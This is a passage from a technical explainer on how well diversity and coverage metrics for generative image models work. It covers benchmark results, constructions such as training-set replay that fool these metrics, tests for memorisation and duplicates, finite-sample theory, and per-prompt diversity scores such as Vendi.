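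The measures also fail it for different reasons. In one dimension, the formula for expected coverage drops from 0.97 when the distributions are identical to about 0.86 at the widest separation, which is too large a change to count as staying level but too small to count as falling. Recall probably fails in 64 dimensions, where it starts well below 1 and then rises as the balls around the spread-out generated samples enclose more of the real data.

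### How Clipped Coverage did

Clipped Coverage passed 14 of the 30 tests by the original criteria, one more than ordinary coverage. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of its failures. In two of them, a perfect generator in 64 dimensions scored 0.947 and 0.941, just under the required 0.95. The other two come from the check with invented modes, where they think the score should fall. Counting all four as passes would raise the total to 18.

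*GICDM* reran the suite with 10,000 samples in most checks instead of 1,000, fixed random seeds, and a revised criterion for invented modes. Clipped Coverage passed 18 checks this time, with no near misses. Recall Cover passed 15, coverage 14, symmetric recall 12, probabilistic recall and β-recall 10 each, and recall 7.

All of these measures except β-recall now passed both mode-dropping checks on direction. Recall Cover had previously failed sequential dropping, and the larger sample plausibly explains its new pass, since each real mode had contained only about 100 samples before. Recall's new pass on simultaneous dropping is less convincing. To pass, a measure must already be lower 95% of the way along the curve, shortly before the modes vanish. Salvy and colleagues computed only 10 or 11 points per curve instead of 20 or 51, so the program may have used the value at the last point, where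 the modes had already gone.

### Is every measure flawed?

Some failures depend on where the thresholds lie. For example, coverage fails on direction in the check with invented modes. Adding the five invented modes lowers its expected value by 0.100, and the program allows a fall of 0.1, so coverage is about equally likely to pass or fail.

Chance affects other results too. When Salvy and colleagues first ran the original program, seven results differed from the published ones. The program derived its random seeds from a Python function whose output changes from one session to the next. β-recall lost both its passes on the sphere and the torus, which reduced its total from 9 to 7. A difference of one or two passes is therefore little evidence that one measure is better than another.

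Eight of the 30 criteria ask for something that distances between a thousand samples can hardly provide:

- Four criteria use the overlapping cubes. To keep the shared volume at 0.2 in 64 dimensions, the second cube moves by only 0.025 along each axis, or 0.20 in a straight line, while two random points in the same cube are about 3.3 apart. None of the six diversity measures passes any of the four.
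- Two concern rounding. At the largest scale, the numbers have a standard deviation of 1,000, so even in the middle a thousand samples lie about 2.5 apart, and rounding moves each by at most 0.5. Räisä and colleagues acknowledge that most failures occur only when the rounding is this fine.
- Two concern one differing column among many. With 1,000 identical columns, the difference raises the typical distance between samples from 44.7 to 45.1. (*GICDM* describes this check as a sixfold difference in variance, but the original suite shifts the mean.) Only β-recall passes one of the two, perhaps because its trained network can learn to emphasise the column.

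Leaving out these eight checks does not overturn the conclusion that Räisä and colleagues drew in 2025, because the best of their six diversity measures would still have passed only 13 of the remaining 22. That conclusion is harder to maintain for a later combination, Clipped Coverage with GICDM's correction for hubs. With 10,000 samples and the revised criteria, this combination passed 22 of the 30 checks and failed only these eight. However, Salvy and colleagues knew the suite when they developed the correction, so this result is weaker evidence than success on new checks would be.

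Räisä and colleagues defend the use of artificial data by arguing that only such data have a known correct score in extreme cases, and that a measure which fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That argument holds for outliers and contraction, because similar failures occurred with images. Recall rose when Naeem and colleagues added distorted faces, and coverage rose when guidance narrowed ADM's output. The argument is weaker for failures that occur only in 64 independent dimensions with 1,000 samples. ImageNet photographs in Inception features were roughly estimated to have about 16 dimensions, and the suite has no tests between 8 and 64. The ball-and-torus check also depends partly on the number of samples, because the two shapes are only 0.1 apart, while a point inside the ball is typically 0.14 from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

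Accepting both high and low scores wherever either is defensible makes less difference. It gives Clipped Coverage two more passes, but coverage still fails for staying near 1 when the generated spread is too small, because a high score there is wrong under any reasonable definition of diversity. Räisä and colleagues also accept that an imperfect measure can be useful, so by "flawed" they mean that users need to know when each measure fails.

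### Advice for testers

Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of the twelve measures to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms. In the Gaussian checks, for example, the best achievable integrated α-precision in 64 dimensions was about 0.5, a value that indicated bad data in fewer dimensions. They also recommend measuring how the scores change with dataset size, since many were still changing at around 10,000 samples.

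A tester should be able to explain why the faults that make a chosen measure fail are absent from the data or do not matter. This is hard because real data can contain several of these faults at once. Räisä and colleagues suggest that if several measures suit the task, testers compute all of them and check whether they agree.

Their checklist recommends probabilistic recall when mode dropping matters, together with precision and probabilistic precision to detect invented modes. It advises against recall when outliers are likely, and recommends symmetric recall for data on closely spaced surfaces. It recommends none of the twelve measures for detecting rounding or a difference in one column among many. Both faults are easy to find by checking whether the values are whole numbers and by comparing each column separately.

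The recommendation to use probabilistic recall fits the results for direction, but it leaves out coverage, which passed both dropping checks on both criteria and very narrowly failed the invention check on direction. A tester who wants to know whether modes are missing could reasonably compute both. If probabilistic recall falls while coverage stays high, the output may have contracted towards the middle of the data.

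## What failures of diversity can a good score hide?

A measure can pass every check on artificial data and still give a high score to a generator that lacks variety. This can happen when the generator covers the right regions but samples parts of them unevenly, or when it lacks variation that the feature network discards. Even a good measure with good features can miss a lack of variety, because a tester compares one finite set of outputs with one finite reference set.

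### A generator that replays its training set

A program that stores 50,000 training photographs and outputs one at random each time can never produce anything new. But if it happens to output each photograph once and the tester uses the same photographs as the reference, its precision, recall and coverage are all 1.

Using held-out photographs as the reference hardly helps, because the training photographs are a fair sample of the same data. If the program outputs 10,000 photographs, about 9,060 will be distinct. Its expected coverage of 10,000 held-out photographs with $k = 5$ is 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a perfect generator.

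FID has the same weakness. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, found that replaying the training set gave an FID of 5.63 against held-out images, much better than a GAN's 38.6. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, similarly found that a "copycat" beat the best models of the time on CIFAR-10 when FID used DINOv2 features. The problem also arises in practice. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) found that memorisation correlated strongly with better FIDs in a competition with more than 11,000 submissions.

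Copying even a few real scans can raise coverage considerably. Nishankar and colleagues replaced some of their 500 generated brain scans with slightly altered copies of real ones. Coverage rose from 0.384 to 0.674 with 10% copies and to 0.982 with 50%. Copies of other patients' scans would have had much the same effect. By the formula for expected coverage, 250 real scans from outside the reference set would alone give coverage of about 0.87.

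### Comparing distances to the training data

Held-out data are more useful for checking whether the output lies too close to the training set. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, measure the distance from each generated sample to its nearest training sample, and do the same for each held-out sample. If the generator is perfect, a generated sample is farther from the training set than a held-out one in half of all pairs. With $m$ generated samples, $n$ held-out samples and $U$ pairs in which the generated sample is farther, the test statistic is

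$$Z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

A strongly negative $Z$ indicates copying, and a strongly positive one indicates that the output is too far from the data.

A generator can pass this test by making two opposite mistakes. If half its outputs are exact copies of training samples and the other half are farther from the training data than every held-out sample, then $U = mn/2$ and $Z = 0$. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells, compute $Z$ in each, and average the results into a score called $C_T$. In one variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, they found a cell with $Z = -8.54$ and another with $Z = 3.30$.

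Local tests also matter because models copy their training data unevenly. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models copy more where training samples are sparse, such as in classes with a lot of internal variety. A rare mode could therefore count as covered only because the model has memorised its few training examples.

The $C_T$ test can mistake mode collapse for copying. Stein and colleagues recomputed $C_T$ with test images in place of the training set. The models couldn't have memorised these images, yet the scores closely followed the original ones. $C_T$ may respond to collapse because a generator that produces only typical images places them in dense regions, where the nearest real image is always close.

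Simple thresholds need a baseline for the same reason. Nishankar and colleagues count a generated scan as memorised if its distance to the closest reference scan is less than the median distance between a reference scan and its nearest neighbour. By this rule, held-out real scans have a "memorisation" rate of 0.478 even though they are not copies, because about half of any fair sample falls below the median.

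Jiralerspong and colleagues build a penalty for copying into a single score. They place a normal distribution on each generated sample and fit its width to the training data. The distribution on a copied training image gets a width near zero, so it assigns almost no probability to the held-out images used for the final score. The score also worsens when images are unrealistic or modes are missing, so a bad score doesn't identify the cause.

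Gulrajani and colleagues instead trained a network to tell generated images from held-out ones. By this measure, the GAN scored slightly better than replay (12.9 against 14.7, where lower is better). But in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) found that with such a network, endless noisy copies of 1,000 MNIST digits scored much better than 60,000 clean digits. The advantage of adding noise disappeared when they limited the network to a fixed set of noisy images.

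Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly, although this takes a lot of manual work. They checked 100,000 images from each generator and found exact copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copies on ImageNet or on the face and bedroom collections. Fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images closely reproduced the content of a training image. They did not design the search to find images assembled from parts of several training images.

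### Two images that stand in for a whole dataset

Thanh-Tung and Tran asked how few training images a generator must memorise to get a perfect score, and found that two are enough for precision and recall with nearest-neighbour balls. They choose the two training images that are farthest apart, at distance $R$. Both are real images, so precision is 1. If the generated set contains only these two images and $k = 1$, each ball has radius $R$. No training image is farther than $R$ from either centre, so the balls contain the whole training set and recall on it is also 1. They probably contain nearly all of a test set too.

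Suppose the real samples are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generator produces only 0 and 12. The ball around each generated sample then has radius 12, and precision and recall are both 1.

The construction needs a change when the generated set is as large as the real one. If the generator produces 0 and 12 three times each, every ball has radius zero and recall is 0.33. But if it produces 0 five times and 12 once, the ball around 12 reaches back to 0 and recall is 1. A ball stays large if its image appears between 1 and $k$ times. With 50,000 samples and $k = 3$, a generator that outputs the second image once in 25,000 draws on average would produce such a ball about 72% of the time.

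Such an exact balance is unlikely to arise by accident, but Thanh-Tung and Tran also produced a less contrived failure. They trained a GAN with a high learning rate to make it collapse. The digits it generated were very bad, yet recall was 1. They attribute this recall to the many outliers such a model produces.

This construction gives low coverage on a large dataset. Coverage is 0.67 in the small example because 0 and 12 also lie on the edges of their neighbours' balls. But an image drawn from the real distribution lies in only $k$ real balls on average, so with 10,000 real samples and $k = 5$, two such images would cover about ten real samples, or 0.1%.

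However, coverage fails in a different construction. Suppose the real samples are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions, so that their balls have a radius of about 1.41. The centre of the sphere is at distance 1 from every real sample and therefore lies inside every ball, so a generator that always outputs the centre has a coverage of 1. Its recall is 0 because the generated balls have radius zero.

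Symmetric recall, the lower of the two scores, would give both generators a low score, but in principle it can also miss mode collapse. If the generator that outputs the centre also produces two stray samples, one far away on each side, the balls around the strays reach back to the centre and each contains nearly half the sphere. With 64 dimensions and strays 100 units away, recall is about 0.97, so both measures would indicate almost complete coverage even though the generator produces only three different outputs.

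### Counting repeats

Coverage doesn't count how many near-copies the ball around each real image contains, so it hardly penalised the program with 50,000 stored photographs. Yet 10,000 outputs from that program would include about 1,000 pairs of identical images. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses such repeats to estimate how many different images a generator can produce.

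Their method is based on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, the probability that $s$ samples include a repeat is approximately

$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}.$$

The probability of drawing a duplicate reaches 50% when $s \approx 1.18\sqrt{N}$, so a tester can detect a limited set of images without seeing most of them. For the program with 50,000 photographs, about 260 samples would give a 50% chance of a duplicate.

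The test has four steps:

1. Draw $s$ samples from the generator.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the closest pairs, for example the top 20.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples. If batches of size $s$ often contain duplicates, the generator has roughly $s^2$ different outputs.

Arora and Zhang tested GANs trained on CelebA, which has about 200,000 faces. A batch of 400 samples from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that it could produce at most 160,000 different faces. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to its random inputs, needed 1,000 samples for the same chance of a duplicate, which suggests about a million faces. On CIFAR-10, another GAN produced duplicates within 50 samples for cars and frogs but needed 500 for aeroplanes and ships. The nearest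 training images were quite different from the duplicates, so these models produced a limited range of images without simply copying their training data.

The estimate depends on how evenly the generator uses its outputs. If one image makes up 10% of the output and the rest never repeats, 20 samples will probably include a duplicate, even though the generator may be able to produce an enormous number of different images. The test therefore measures something closer to the effective number of outputs, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$. It is useful for finding collapse but not for estimating how many distinct outputs the generator can produce.

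The test also requires images that people can compare. Arora and Zhang couldn't reach a clear result for variational autoencoders because the faces were too blurry. For bedrooms, the closest pairs were corrupted images that shared a noise pattern. *GAIT* (2019) automates the comparison by counting pairs closer than a fixed distance, set so that real MNIST digits give an estimate of about ten. With that threshold, the test counts digit classes, so it would not detect a generator that draws each digit in only one handwriting.

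### Modes too rare for the sample

If a mode has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a reference set of 10,000 real samples misses it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the set contains no examples of the mode, no score computed from the set can depend on whether the generator produces that mode. The set needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. With $k = 5$, the mode needs at least six examples before its balls can stay inside it, and the set needs about 105,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including that many.

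Even with a large reference set, an average would not reveal the loss. Dropping the mode changes coverage by about 0.0001, but in Dufour and colleagues' study of random seeds, coverage varied with a standard deviation of 0.0016 when the generated images were redrawn. A tester who cares about the mode should collect examples of it and score them separately, or search the generator's output for it. If 30,000 generated samples contain none, the tester can be 95% confident that the generator produces the mode less than once in 10,000 draws.

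Gulrajani and colleagues argue that no sample-based test can establish complete coverage, but that no sample-based application will depend on it either. This is reasonable for someone who will draw a few thousand random images, but less convincing for a hospital that wants synthetic scans of one rare disease, because the hospital would deliberately ask for the rare mode.

### What theory says about finite samples

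Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, study when a finite real sample is enough to choose the better of two models. They call a measure weakly evaluable if some algorithm can, with high probability, choose a model whose error is at most a fixed multiple of the other's, plus a small tolerance, and strongly evaluable if that multiple is 1. The required sample size must not depend on the models or the true distribution.

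Their result on coverage concerns the "coverage profile", which uses probabilities and not balls. If $q^*$ is the true distribution and $q$ the model, it is

$$\Pr_{x \sim q^*}\left[\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of real data to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the correct probability. Lower is better. Aiyer and colleagues proved that for every $N \ge 2$ this measure is not even weakly evaluable.

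The proof relies on the jump at $N$. Suppose $N = 2$ and there are two kinds of digit, eights and others. Model A produces 55% eights and model B produces 5%.

| True share of eights | Coverage profile of A | Coverage profile of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10.0001% | 0 | 0.10 |

In the first row, A gives the other digits exactly half their true probability, so they all count as poorly covered. In the second row, it gives them slightly more than half, so none do. This changes which model scores better, even though no practical sample can distinguish 10% from 10.0001%. Any fixed multiple fails if eights are made rare enough in the example.

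The measure becomes strongly evaluable under two assumptions together. Every outcome that can occur must have a true probability of at least $\gamma$, and for both models every ratio $q^*(x)/q(x)$ must differ from $N$ by at least $\alpha$. The first assumption alone is not enough. With both, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to have as many real samples as the larger of these two numbers:

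$$\frac{3}{\gamma}\left(1+\frac{N}{\alpha}\right)^2\ln\frac{4}{\gamma\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $N = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1/10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about ten million.

The theorem does not directly apply to Naeem and colleagues' coverage metric, which has no such threshold on probabilities. It is more relevant to Recall Cover, whose large-sample limit has the same kind of jump at a third of the real density. The overlap of two distributions has no jump, and Aiyer and colleagues show that its complement, the total variation distance, is weakly evaluable with a multiple of 3. But their algorithms may use each model's exact probabilities, which many image generators cannot supply.

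### One picture for each prompt

Suppose a text-to-image model always returns the same image for a given prompt, and that image was drawn at random from those a fully varied model could produce. If a tester generates one image for each of 10,000 prompts, the images from the two models will have the same statistical distribution, so no measure computed on the pooled images could distinguish the models.

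Drawing several images per class or prompt does not show how varied each class is if the tester pools them all into one score. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports a recall of up to 0.62 on 50,000 ImageNet images, higher than DiT-XL/2's 0.57, as part of its evidence for mode coverage. This pooled recall does not measure variety within each class, because a photograph of one dog breed can fall in a ball around a generated dog of another breed.

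The remedy is to generate several images for each prompt and compare them with one another. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) does this for $n$ prompts with $m$ images each. If $F(G_i^p)$ is the feature vector of image $i$ for prompt $p$, its diversity score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos\big(F(G_i^p), F(G_j^p)\big)\right).$$

A model that always produces the same picture for a given prompt scores 0. But the score measures how far apart the images are, not how many distinct images there are. With eight images per prompt, a model that alternates between two pictures with a cosine similarity of 0 would score 0.57.

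Failed images can also make a model look diverse. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) used a similar score on 200 prompts with eight images each and found that reinforcement learning lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.24. To check whether the model had merely stopped making varied mistakes, the study repeated the comparison using only correct images. The score still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so most of the lost variety was among correct images.

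Distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slower one, can have the same effect. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) sampled 128 images per prompt throughout training. At the same guidance scale, the distillation method DMD2 lost variety late in training, while MeanFlow kept it. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) shows a distilled model that generates similar couches from different noise. In one comparison, the paper's correction raised a diversity score based on DINOv3 by 30%, from 0.2324 to 0.3029, while FID improved by only 5%, from 36.05 to 34.36.

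### Variety that the reference set lacks

Coverage and recall can only test for variety that the reference set contains. If every street photograph in the reference set was taken in daylight, a generator that cannot produce a street at night can still score perfectly.

A tester can accidentally narrow the reference set by how they select it. When Nishankar and colleagues took brain scans in filename order, two sets of real scans came from different hospitals, and their test detected a difference between them. The difference disappeared when they drew one scan from each patient in random order.

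Sometimes the reference set is another model's output. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports a recall of 1.00 and an FID of 0.00 for the base model, which indicates that the base model's own images were the reference set. Recall here measures how much of the base model's variety remains, so new variety does not raise it. CADS, a sampling method meant to increase variety, had a recall of only 0.65, although it scored higher than the base model on a measure that needs no reference (97.4 against 94.1).

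That other measure is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022. The tester chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images, computes the similarity of every pair among $n$ images, and divides the resulting matrix by $n$. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

The score falls when images repeat. Ten identical images score 1, and ten images with no similarity to one another score 10. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog have a similarity of 0, five copies of each score 2, while nine copies of the cat and one of the dog score 1.38. *PALATE* (2025) notes that the score can reveal duplication even when coverage looks high.

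This score has the opposite weakness to coverage, because it rises with variety that the data lack. If nine tenths of the data are cats, a generator that produces equal numbers of cats and dogs scores higher than the data. It still scores higher if it replaces the dogs with a picture of static. A tester should also compute the score for an equally large set of real images, if one is available, and treat a large difference in either direction as a reason to look at the pictures.

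Variety in the prompts can also raise the score. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) separates this from variety that the model adds. Its version of the score rose quickly when prompts left the type of animal open and slowly when they specified it. The score also depends on the choice of similarity function and image encoder. *CuRe* (2025), which studies images of cultural artefacts, calls this dependence the score's main drawback.

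People also need to know which kind of variety to judge. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets of images was more diverse. With four images per set, people answered correctly 30% of the time when the question named no attribute and 82.5% of the time when it named one, such as the colour of apples. With eight images per set and a named attribute, accuracy was 53.3%, but it rose to 77.9% when people first counted the different versions.

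The researchers then used this method to compare five text-to-image models and checked the Vendi score against people's answers. With the best features, the score agreed with people about 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 80% for pairs of models that differed more, so the score is less reliable when two models are similar.
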